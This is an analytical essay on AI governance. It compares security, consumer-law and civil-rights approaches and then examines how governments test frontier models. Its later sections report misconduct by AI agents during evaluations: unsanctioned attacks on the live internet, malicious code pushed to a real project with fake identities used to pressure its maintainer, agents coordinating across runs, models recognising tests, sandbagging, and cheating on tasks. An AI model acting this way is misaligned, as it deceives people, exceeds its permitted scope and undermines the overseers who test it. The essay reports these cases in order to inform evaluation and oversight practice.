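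Public Citizen, Irreplaceable Education Fund and two other advocacy groups want to take the Unfair Competition Law much further. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) targets Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. It cites recent accidents, such as an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, and the companies' own warnings that AI could cause mass deaths. The groups argue that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent this and that a court must stop them.

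Those warnings help show danger, but they undermine any claim of deception, since it is hard to accuse a company of hiding a risk that its chief executive discusses in public. The groups would probably do better to argue that the companies' conduct is unfair or unlawful. Unlike Bonta, they must also show that they lost money or property, which this law has required of private plaintiffs since 2004. California's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes meet this requirement by showing that it diverted its own resources to deal with the problem.

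### Chatbots, children and defective products

Cases about children are much closer to the traditional work of consumer law. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed misuse of the product. Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reported that, a month after the suit was filed, Attorney General Bonta was "encouraged" by a talk with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the suit and other harms to children.

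Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally on 1 June 2026. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, accuses them of marketing ChatGPT to children while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. The ten counts include deceptive practices, negligence, public nuisance and strict liability, and the state wants up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). A group of state attorneys general brought another suit on 14 October, the day the FTC sent its demands. By mid-November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to children and dangerous advice to adults, Boone reported. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.

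Strict liability comes from product liability law, under which a manufacturer must pay for injuries from a defect even if it was careful. A product can be defective because of its design or because it lacks an adequate warning. To prove a design defect, plaintiffs in many states must show that the manufacturer could have used a safer design at reasonable cost. A parent might argue, for example, that a chatbot should have ended a conversation about self-harm and directed the child to a crisis line.

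Courts developed these rules for cars and machines, so plaintiffs first have to persuade a judge that a chatbot is a product. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let the case proceed, treating the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. In the EU, a 2024 directive requires member states to treat software, including AI, as a product in their liability laws from 9 December 2026.

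Product liability could also help people who never used the model. Many American courts let injured bystanders sue a manufacturer, such as a pedestrian hit by a car whose brakes failed. But a hospital attacked by someone using a jailbroken model would have to prove more than Garcia did. It would need to identify the model and show that better safeguards would have prevented the attack. It would also have to persuade the court that the developer should be liable for a criminal's decision, which is easier if the developer could have foreseen the crime. Product liability often doesn't cover purely financial losses.

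### How well consumer law can deal with catastrophic risk

Supporters of using consumer law to address catastrophic risk can point out that the law already exists, so the FTC and the states do not have to wait for Congress to define a frontier model. They can also demand documents that AISI and CAISI can only request. Their lawsuits create a public record in which anyone can read California's allegations and OpenAI's eventual answers, whereas the threshold in Executive Order 14409 is secret. Because each state has its own attorney general, a company cannot end all scrutiny by winning over the White House.

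Consumer law can also address harm that has not yet happened. The FTC may act against a practice that is likely to cause injury, and California wants an order that would change how OpenAI runs its next tests. The FTC's data security orders have often required outside assessments every two years, and the agency could require something similar for the isolation of dangerous models. Such an order would have to be precise. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because it required "reasonable" data security without specifying what the company had to do. To write a precise order about AI testing, the FTC would need people who understand how agents escape.

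Timing is a more serious problem. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and California sued four months later. That was quick for a lawsuit, and the delay did little harm because the agents accessed only five customer datasets. After an attack on a power grid or the release of an engineered virus, a complaint filed four months later would be nearly useless to the victims. Damages could not make up for the harm if it exceeded the developer's assets. According to the Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint, Anthropic warned in a filing for investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

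Deception law also makes it easier to sue a developer that promises strong safeguards and falls short than one that sells a dangerous product but promises nothing, so company lawyers have a reason to keep safety statements vague. State laws that require developers to publish safety frameworks reduce this problem by giving prosecutors statements they can later check. An unfairness or nuisance claim does not depend on the developer's statements, but the government must then prove that the product is dangerous.

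Proving the danger requires technical skills that consumer agencies mostly lack. The FTC's staff are mainly lawyers and economists, and the agency has no counterpart to AISI's cyber ranges. It can hire experts and read a company's test results, but it would have trouble showing that those results understate a model's danger. It also has no intelligence service to tell it which hostile groups are using the model.

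CAISI could fill part of this gap by giving its test results to the FTC, though developers might then stop volunteering their models for testing.

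## Civil rights: AI as a source of unequal treatment, and the three framings compared

When an employer uses a model to rank job applicants, the employer is the customer, but the applicants suffer if the ranking is unfair. This can happen even when the model does everything its developer advertised. People who see AI as a civil-rights problem therefore ask whether everyone the model affects, not just the customer, gets the equal treatment, fair procedure and privacy they are legally entitled to.

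Discrimination is the most familiar wrong. An employer might treat people worse because of their race, sex, age or disability ("disparate treatment"), or use a neutral-looking rule that screens out one group more than others without a good reason ("disparate impact"). *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) lists "unequal performance across groups" as a separate risk, because a system can also work worse for some people, for example when speech recognition makes more errors with certain accents.

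A decision can also wrong people if they have no way to check it. Houston's school district rated its teachers with a formula that a private company kept secret, and teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. In 2017 a federal judge let their lawsuit go ahead because the teachers could not check whether their scores were right. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats due process as a civil-rights question alongside nondiscrimination and privacy, and presents whistleblowers as a way to counter such trade secrecy.

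Governments enforce these rights against employers, landlords and banks, but they also hire staff, police the streets, decide on visas and spy on people. Security officials usually present the state as protecting people, but civil-rights cases are often brought against it.

### How auditors look for discrimination

The simplest audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. Suppose a hiring tool recommends interviewing 120 of 400 white applicants and 30 of 150 Black applicants. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, so the ratio is 20 ÷ 30, or about 0.67. Since 1978, US federal guidelines have treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a test called the four-fifths rule.

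If the tool were equally likely to pick any applicant, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. With a tenth as many applicants and the same ratio, it would arise by chance about half the time. Even when the gap is large and reliable, an employer who is sued can defend the tool by showing that it measures something the job requires. Applicants can still win if the employer refused to adopt an equally good method that would have excluded fewer of them.

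Selection rates don't account for applicants' qualifications, so auditors also use matched applications. For a 2004 paper, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with about 5,000 invented résumés. Those with white-sounding names got about 50% more calls than equally good ones with Black-sounding names. Auditors can cheaply test a model the same way by giving it thousands of copies of a résumé that differ only in the name.

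This test shows whether the name affects the model's score, but not what an employer would do with that score. The result may also change with the job or the instructions. A developer cannot test every use of a general-purpose model, so each employer has to audit its own use. Hacking is different because a model that writes a working exploit for a tester can probably write one for anyone who gets past its safeguards.

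Before any of this, the organisation writes an impact assessment that sets out what the system will decide, whom it will affect, what could go wrong and how people can appeal. The assessment is of little use unless someone who reads it can stop the project.

Since 2023, New York City has required employers to have an independent auditor check automated hiring tools every year, and to publish the selection rates and ratios by sex and race. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that the city's consumer agency had found one possible violation among 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors had found at least 17 among the same companies.

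### How the law stands in late 2026

The US government has largely stopped enforcing the law on disparate impact. In April 2025, Trump ordered agencies to stop relying on it as far as the law allows. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) then told its staff to close their remaining disparate-impact complaints by the end of September. But Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue.

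Derek Mobley claims that screening software from the company Workday rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disabilities. Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, let him sue Workday as an agent of the employers. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. If courts ultimately accept the agent theory, the developer of a hiring tool may be liable as well as the employer.

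Several states have moved the other way. California's rules on automated hiring took effect in October 2025 and require employers to keep the data for four years. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. His order singled out Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, which the state's lawmakers had already postponed once.

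The EU's AI Act classifies hiring and credit scoring as high-risk uses. Developers must examine their training data for bias, and some users must assess the effect on fundamental rights. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027.

### Whether the security framing crowds these harms out

Critics of the security framing say that it draws attention and money away from work on discrimination. Both testing institutes changed their remit in 2025, and the British one explicitly dropped bias from its remit. Stronger evidence is that lawmakers and officials exempt security uses from civil-rights rules. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes. In the United States, an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office told agencies to test "high-impact" AI and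 assess its effects before using it, but exempted national security systems. Whether a program that flags suspicious travellers needs an impact assessment might therefore depend on whether officials call it border management or national security.

A second complaint is that security agencies will use AI to watch the public. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) make this argument in a court brief filed with their *Unopposed Motion* (2026). Federal agencies already buy large amounts of personal data from commercial brokers. The Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in 2021 that it had bought location data from American phones for two and a half years, and that its analysts needed only internal approval to search it. Another data supplier to the military collected users' locations through a weather app and a popular Muslim prayer app.

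A file of this kind may show the movements of thousands of phones without naming their owners. Analysts would need a long time to identify each owner, but an AI system can do so by matching the movements with other records, and can add what the person reads, says online and believes. Border agents already stop drivers whose travel patterns a program flags as suspicious. Mistakes can also be serious. American police have wrongly arrested at least 12 people after face recognition software misidentified them.

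Much of this is probably legal. The main federal law on stored communications dates from 1986 and restricts what the government can demand from phone and internet companies, but not what it can buy from brokers. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police need a warrant to obtain a week of someone's phone locations. Defence agencies say the ruling does not cover data that anyone can buy.

The brief gives good evidence about the purchases but less about AI. The ACLU and CDT acknowledge that the public knows little about how agencies now use AI. The Pentagon denies any such plan. According to the radio station WFMD, its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February 2026 that it had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans" and called such surveillance illegal. This denial offers limited reassurance, because an agency that buys data in bulk may not regard that as mass surveillance.

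Critics also object to who decides how much risk is acceptable. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a paper from AI Now, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that talk of an arms race has allowed AI companies to set risk thresholds that democratic institutions should set. They think the military's traditional safety standards are stricter than the companies' and want to restore them, whereas some other critics make the same complaint about defence agencies.

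They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr distinguished between adding up harm across society and giving extra weight to a heavy loss that falls on one person. By the second method, disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. He observed that military organisations and autocracies tend to use the first method, while democracies use both. Civil-rights law also gives weight to the individual, since an applicant can win a case over a hiring tool that works well for almost everyone else.

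The paper is less useful on discrimination, which is not its main subject. Its dismissal of dangerous capabilities as speculative is also hard to defend now, because models broke into real companies in the summer of 2026. But Khlaaf and Myers West are right that a high score on a general test does not show that a model is fit for a particular military use, such as choosing targets.

The security framing did not cause most of the retreat, and this is the best reply to the charge of crowding out. Trump's order on disparate impact appealed to merit and equal treatment, and he would probably have issued it even if AI models had no hacking ability. In Britain, the Equality Act applies to an employer that uses a biased model, regardless of what AISI studies. A specialist institute can leave bias to other bodies if they have the staff and powers to deal with it. Abiri argues for stronger rules on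 security grounds, so the security framing does not always favour weaker ones. The critics' case is therefore much stronger on exemptions and surveillance than on the institutes' research priorities.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic tried to limit how the military could use its models, and the government responded with a national security power. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept bans on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. This account comes from the U.S. District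 Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the ruling in one of two lawsuits that followed.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would label it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

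The Pentagon issued two formal designations against Anthropic, each under a different law, that let the government exclude a supplier that might expose it to spying or sabotage. According to the think tank R Street, no American company had received such a designation before. Anthropic challenged each one in a different court, and the courts disagreed.

In California, Judge Lin, who is also hearing the Workday case, ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for criticising it, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. The government offered only a four-page memo to justify its three measures, and wrote it after taking two of them. Its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and relied instead on a loss of trust in the company. Lin doubted that officials feared sabotage, because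 they had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security and were still discussing how to use its Mythos model.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The law in that case, passed in 2018, defines supply chain risk more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority read it to cover any person who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, even with good intentions. Anthropic has no way to switch off a model the military already has, but it trains each new version, and the court said the Pentagon could not keep using old ones.

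The majority also held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of the company's opinions. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had meant to stop deceit and subversion, not open refusals. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided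 with the government in three major cases since 2018. The designation stays in force in the meantime.

The dispute strongly supports the critics on one point. The government used a security power against a company that would not drop its limits on surveillance and weapons, and none of the reasons that Bot Mutiny lists from the D.C. Circuit's opinion involved a test of the model. One reason was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, though the company suggested this was a misunderstanding.

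The Pentagon also has a serious argument. Voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive, and commanders need to know that their software will work during an operation. These are good reasons to buy from another company, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but they don't explain why a defence contractor should stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

Anthropic's limits also protected the public only weakly. The company could not see how the military used Claude, so it could enforce the limits only through the contract. The ACLU and CDT cite press reports that Anthropic had not objected to the use of Claude on data collected under foreign intelligence law, which may include Americans' messages. Both lawsuits concern the company's own rights. Neither court had to decide whether the Pentagon may use AI to monitor Americans, and the people it might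 monitor were not parties.

### One model under three framings

A hypothetical American company sells a model with three faults. It writes working exploits when someone jailbreaks it, its safeguards fail although the company advertises them as reliable, and it rates equally qualified job applicants differently depending on their names. The table compares what could happen in the United States.

| | National security | Consumer protection | Civil rights |
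|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | The exploits | The failed safeguards | The unequal ratings |
| Who acts | The Commerce Department, advised by security agencies | The FTC, state attorneys general and customers | Rejected applicants, the EEOC and state civil-rights agencies |
| Law | Export controls | Section 5 of the FTC Act and state consumer laws | Title VII and state laws on hiring |
| Proof | Tests of hacking ability and intelligence about attackers; a forecast may be enough | The advertising, compared with the company's records and test results | Selection rates or matched applications, and whether the tool measures what the job requires |
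| Publicity | Mostly secret | Confidential investigation, then a public lawsuit | Confidential complaint, then a public lawsuit |
| Remedy | Restriction or withdrawal of the model | Changes to claims and practices, penalties and sometimes refunds | A job or back pay, changes to the tool and, for intentional discrimination, damages |

The remedies also differ in speed. R Street reports that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its export-control order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, and that the company had disabled both models for everyone by midnight. Mobley sued Workday in February 2023 and waited more than two years for permission to bring other applicants into the case. A government that fears an attack next week needs the faster procedure. But an official who can withdraw a model in an evening, without publishing a reason, can also make a serious mistake before anyone can object.

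The same evidence can support more than one framing. A successful jailbreak shows the Commerce Department that criminals could obtain the exploits, and shows the FTC that the advertising may be false. If the company had also advertised its model as unbiased, the matched applications could support another deception claim.

Consumer law can deal with discrimination directly. In 2023 the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using face recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and did so more often in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. The company accepted a five-year ban on using the technology. This route is less useful to a job applicant, because the FTC chooses its own cases and cannot order an employer to hire anyone.

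The security framing blocks the other two mainly through secrecy. Suppose a defence contractor uses the invented model to choose staff for a classified project and rejects a qualified applicant. Without the model's scores, its instructions and the records of other applicants, she might not be able to prove even a strong discrimination case. The contractor may reply that this material is classified, and the government can ask the court to exclude it under the state secrets privilege. Title VII also lets employers reject people who do not meet a job's security requirements, and courts rarely review security clearance decisions.

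People who challenge surveillance must usually first show that the government watched them. Amnesty International's American branch lost a Supreme Court case in 2013 because it could not show this. The Wikimedia Foundation had enough public evidence to get further, but in 2021 an appeals court dismissed its case against the NSA on state secrets grounds. Khlaaf and Myers West add that outsiders may be unable to examine either companies' AI models or the military's uses of them, because both are kept secret.

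Withdrawing a model can destroy evidence too. When a model has rejected an applicant, her expert needs to run the matched résumés on the same version, and cannot do so after the company has switched it off for everyone. A court can order the company to preserve a copy, but only if someone asks in time.

Security measures may themselves treat people unequally. The June order covered all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, according to R Street. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the order's breadth unprecedented. An employer that responded by refusing to hire anyone born abroad would probably break the law, because many of those people are citizens or permanent residents. Account checks may keep some criminals away from the exploits, but they also give companies, and any agency that can demand their records,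 a list of who uses the model and for what.

Open proceedings can also endanger security. If California or the FTC published the invented model's jailbreak in a complaint, criminals could use it before the company fixed it. Judges already seal parts of the record in similar cases, such as those involving trade secrets. A testing body could likewise keep the jailbreak and the exploits secret but publish the hiring results, since a table of résumé ratings would not help a hacker.

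## How a government tests a model, and what it needs to do so

A government needs six things to test models and have the results used: access to the models, skilled staff, secure computing, knowledge of real threats, sound methods, and enough standing that others act on its findings. Together these make up its evaluation capacity. If any one is missing, the results may be wrong or go unused.

In a hypothetical case, a company is about to release a model that is unusually good at hacking, and ministers want to know whether the model would help a criminal gang shut down a regional water company. The gang can already steal passwords and lock office computers for ransom, but none of its members understands the industrial controllers that run pumps and valves.

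### Choosing what to test

Testers start by describing the threat: who would attack, what they would attack, and what stops them today. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), a set of best practices illustrated with cyber examples, bases the design of a test on this description. If a criminal gang wants to attack industrial equipment but can't operate the controllers, ministers would learn almost nothing from a test of whether the model can write convincing phishing emails. They need to know whether it can get from an office network into the control network and operate the equipment there.

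Classified knowledge helps most when testers choose tasks. An intelligence agency may know which gangs have attacked water companies and where they gave up, and a cyber defence agency may know which old controllers the companies still run. Testers without this knowledge tend to use whatever tasks are easy to get, and may accurately measure a threat that nobody faces. Some staff therefore need security clearances, and any task built from classified material has to run on computers approved for it.

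The testers then choose tasks that resemble the threat. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute started by adapting public "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver looks for a hidden string. It then began building its own ranges because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and seldom included the monitoring that defenders use. The ranges mix several operating systems, copy the layout of real networks and include defensive tools.

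Public puzzles also have public solutions, which a model may have memorised during training. Irregular keeps its own tasks private and designs them not to overlap with public ones, according to its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. Building such tasks takes people who have attacked real networks, and they are expensive to hire.

To interpret a score, testers also need a human baseline, which they get by giving the same tasks to people. In AISI's tests of open-ended scientific questions, experts with doctorates or similar experience scored only 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. A model that scored 45% in biology would have beaten the experts, but an official who didn't know the baseline might think it mediocre. For hacking, AISI relies on experts' estimates of how long each task takes a person, which are much cheaper than timing people but may be wrong.

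For the water company attack, the best baseline would be a group of people with the gang's skills who attempt it with only the internet and existing tools. A second group would also use the model, and the difference between the two groups' results would be the uplift. Such a study takes weeks to organise, so a government has to recruit the volunteers and measure the first group before the new model arrives.

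### Getting access to the model

Testers need the model both with and without its safeguards, and *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that companies should report results for both versions. If testers had only the public version and it refused every request, ministers would not learn what a gang could do after finding a jailbreak. Testing only the version without safeguards might lead ministers to restrict a model whose filters work well.

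Testers can also find weak points faster if the company explains how its filters work, and can interpret a strange result better if they can read the model's step-by-step reasoning. This information would be valuable to competitors, so a company will hesitate to share it unless the law protects it. In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose such material without authorisation, and freedom-of-information law exempts it from mandatory release. A testing body also needs its own rules on which other agencies may see a company's secrets.

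Time is often the scarcest part of access. A single successful attack on Zero Energy typically took GPT-6 Astra almost two days. Testers can run many attempts at once, but they also have to connect the model to their tools, repeat runs that broke down and study the results. The company then needs time to fix what they found. A testing body that gets the model three days before release can ask it a set of questions but will struggle to do much more. The testing body may also receive an early version that is weaker than the one customers get, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview.

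No testing body has time to test every model. In its first year, UK AISI concentrated on models likely to match or surpass the best existing ones.

### Getting the model's best performance

A model on its own only produces text. To attack a network, it needs a scaffold, which is software that lets it run commands, use other programs and break a long task into parts. Building a good scaffold is a large part of elicitation.

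A poor scaffold can hide a lot of a model's ability. AISI compared scaffolds on SWE-bench, a public test of software engineering. In late 2024, the best scaffold built by outside developers raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the best model with a basic scaffold. New models with basic scaffolds did not match the previous generation with good ones. A government that tests a model with a basic scaffold may therefore underestimate, by a generation, what the people it worries about can do with it. The gap had narrowed by late 2025, though perhaps only because the best scores were approaching the maximum.

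Specialised tools have a similar effect. In an early AISI evaluation, an Anthropic model with access to bioinformatics software matched and sometimes exceeded human experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Bio risks and broken guardrails*.

Testers also limit how long a model may work, usually by capping its tokens, the fragments of text that it reads and writes. Raising the cap used to mostly add expense because, as UK AISI explains, earlier models lost track of what they had done and could not recover from mistakes. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that larger budgets now improve performance. It tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on The Last Ones and on a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Each doubling of the budget improved performance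 by about the same amount, and the paper found no point at which the gains stopped.

A test score is hard to interpret without knowing the test's budget. A hostile state can spend far more on one attack than a testing body can spend on one test. Raising the cap on the test budget also changes how fast the best models appear to improve, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*.

Testers can also overdo elicitation. If they adjust the instructions until the model passes the same tasks they will score it on, they will overstate its ability. They can avoid this by adjusting the set-up on one group of tasks and scoring the model on another.

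### How much a score can settle

Suppose the testers in the invented case set 40 tasks, and ministers have decided to restrict any model that can do at least 60% of tasks like these. The model solves 26, or 65%, which appears to put it clearly above the threshold.

But the 40 tasks are only a sample of what an attacker might need to do, and another 40 could have produced a different score. The 95% confidence interval, calculated with the Wilson method, runs from about 50% to 78%. A model that could really do only 55% of such tasks would still solve 26 or more of the 40 about 13% of the time. The test therefore cannot establish whether the model is above the 60% threshold.

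Repeating each task ten times, as AISI usually does, averages out the luck of a single attempt, but the testers still have only 40 tasks. If the model kept scoring 65%, they would need about 370 tasks for the bottom of the interval to rise above 60%, and few companies would delay a release while a government wrote the other 330.

Ministers can deal with this by choosing a rule in advance. They could restrict every model unless its whole interval lies below 60%, which would restrict this one, or restrict a model only when its whole interval lies above 60%, which would let this one through. They should also be able to explain why they chose 60%. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* used the same figure in a worked example and called it arbitrary.

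The number of attempts can also change the result of a test. If the model takes over a simulated water company in 5% of its attempts, it has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts (1 − 0.95^50).

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success, at 5% per attempt | Chance of at least one success, at 1% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% |
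| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The model will probably fail a single attempt at the attack but succeed at least once in fifty, so a tester's conclusion about whether it can carry out the attack depends on how many attempts they run. Even ten failures in a row are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a success rate as high as 26%. Testers use the term "pass@k" for the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. AISI mainly reports pass rates from its pre-release tests, according to AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*.

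This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the model always fails because it does not understand one type of controller, fifty attempts may be no better than one. A real water company might also notice the first failure and lock the intruder out. But the gang could instead attack fifty similar companies once each, with the same 92% chance of getting into at least one. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, fifty attacks would cost about $8,400.

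Finally, evaluators have to check how the model got its score. Two models with the same pass rate can differ in how likely they are to cause disruption or misreport their progress. A software bug can also make a task impossible, and models sometimes cheat. Evaluators find these problems by reading transcripts, the records of what the model did, but a long attack produces far more text than a person can read closely. AISI has released a tool called Transect that helps them decide which parts to examine.

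### From a score to a decision

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that it is often unclear how well an ability a model shows in a test carries over to another setting. Testers can predict how the model would do on similar tasks, but a real water company has staff, alarms and old equipment that a simulation may lack. Engineers who know the real network need to estimate how much each difference would help or hinder an attacker.

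*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) offers a template for safety cases that covers "inability" arguments, which try to show that a model lacks the skill to do serious harm. That argument is now difficult to make for the leading models, since two of them have taken over Zero Energy. Their developers have to argue mainly that safeguards will prevent harm, and those safeguards can fail as soon as someone finds a new jailbreak.

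The result then has to reach people who can act on it, and they need different things. The company needs the jailbreak itself so it can fix its filters. The cyber defence agency needs to know how the model got in so it can tell water companies what to repair. Ministers need a short estimate of the danger, including how uncertain it is, before they decide whether to restrict the model.

AISI uses its findings in its work with AI companies, national security partners and other governments, according to the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. The Zero Energy result also led the NCSC to publicly warn organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, as Constantin reported. If a testing body has no such partners, or reports only after the model's release, the company may be the only one able to address the danger.

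### AISI's accident in July 2026

In a cyber test, testers give a capable model hacking tools and tell it to break into a target, often with the model's filters off. They therefore run the model's commands in a sandbox, which limits its access to other systems, as AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains. In July 2026, two models that AISI was testing used their internet access against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the models this access, and none of them tried to break out of the sandbox.

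AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine exercise to compare a new range with an existing one. The institute tested seven models in 122 runs. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread across ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

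The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. They might have caught it days earlier with a system for monitoring the evaluation as it ran.

AISI's own mistakes contributed. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task appear solvable only by going outside the permitted scope. But the model also misbehaved in runs where it had everything it needed. The testers had not told it to avoid deceiving people or misusing the internet, because such instructions had seemed unnecessary for models trained to behave well. They had accepted the risk of open internet access when testing weaker models and did not reconsider it quickly enough.

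AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and, with help from the NCSC, tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed how it designs the tests and their environments (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 1 October 2026). It could then resume most of its testing. The riskiest tests had stopped for about two months, which is a large part of the four to seven months by which open models trail closed ones at hacking.

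The new controls may also lead testers to underestimate a model. Real attackers download tools and look things up, so a model without internet access may perform worse in a test than it would for a criminal. AISI wants controls precise enough to let the model fetch what it needs without letting it contact strangers.

Private testers have the same problem. In October 2026, AI agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff during an evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs. They got no private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. The evaluation concerned alignment, meaning whether models behave as intended, so tests of behaviour, like tests of hacking, need secure computing.

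In November, the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments*, which gives guidance for such tests. It advises testers to limit what an agent may do, use passwords and keys that expire quickly, and practise emergency shutdowns. It also warns against relying only on instructions or the model's own safeguards, which is roughly what AISI had done in July.

### Models that recognise tests

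In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox to see what it could learn about its surroundings. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

A model that can recognise a test may behave well only because it is being tested. It may also deliberately underperform to appear less capable, which researchers call sandbagging. By the end of 2025, AISI had seen models sandbag when told to, but had no evidence of a model doing so spontaneously. It has also compared ten detection methods in a game where one team tries to identify the models that another team has set up to underperform.

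The July accident points to the opposite danger, in which a model treats real people as part of a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created the evaluation in simulations and studied the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 frequently concluded that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was worse in Mythos 5.

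Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even if the model wrote that the scenario wasn't real. This is sensible because a model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can do as much damage as one that knows it isn't.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in these tests, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness of being tested. The cause matters a great deal for tests of propensity, whose purpose Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) sums up as "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?"

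Researchers can make simulations more realistic, or change one detail at a time to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Both methods work better if the developer shares records of real use for testers to imitate. A government cannot easily collect such records.

### Tests that become too easy

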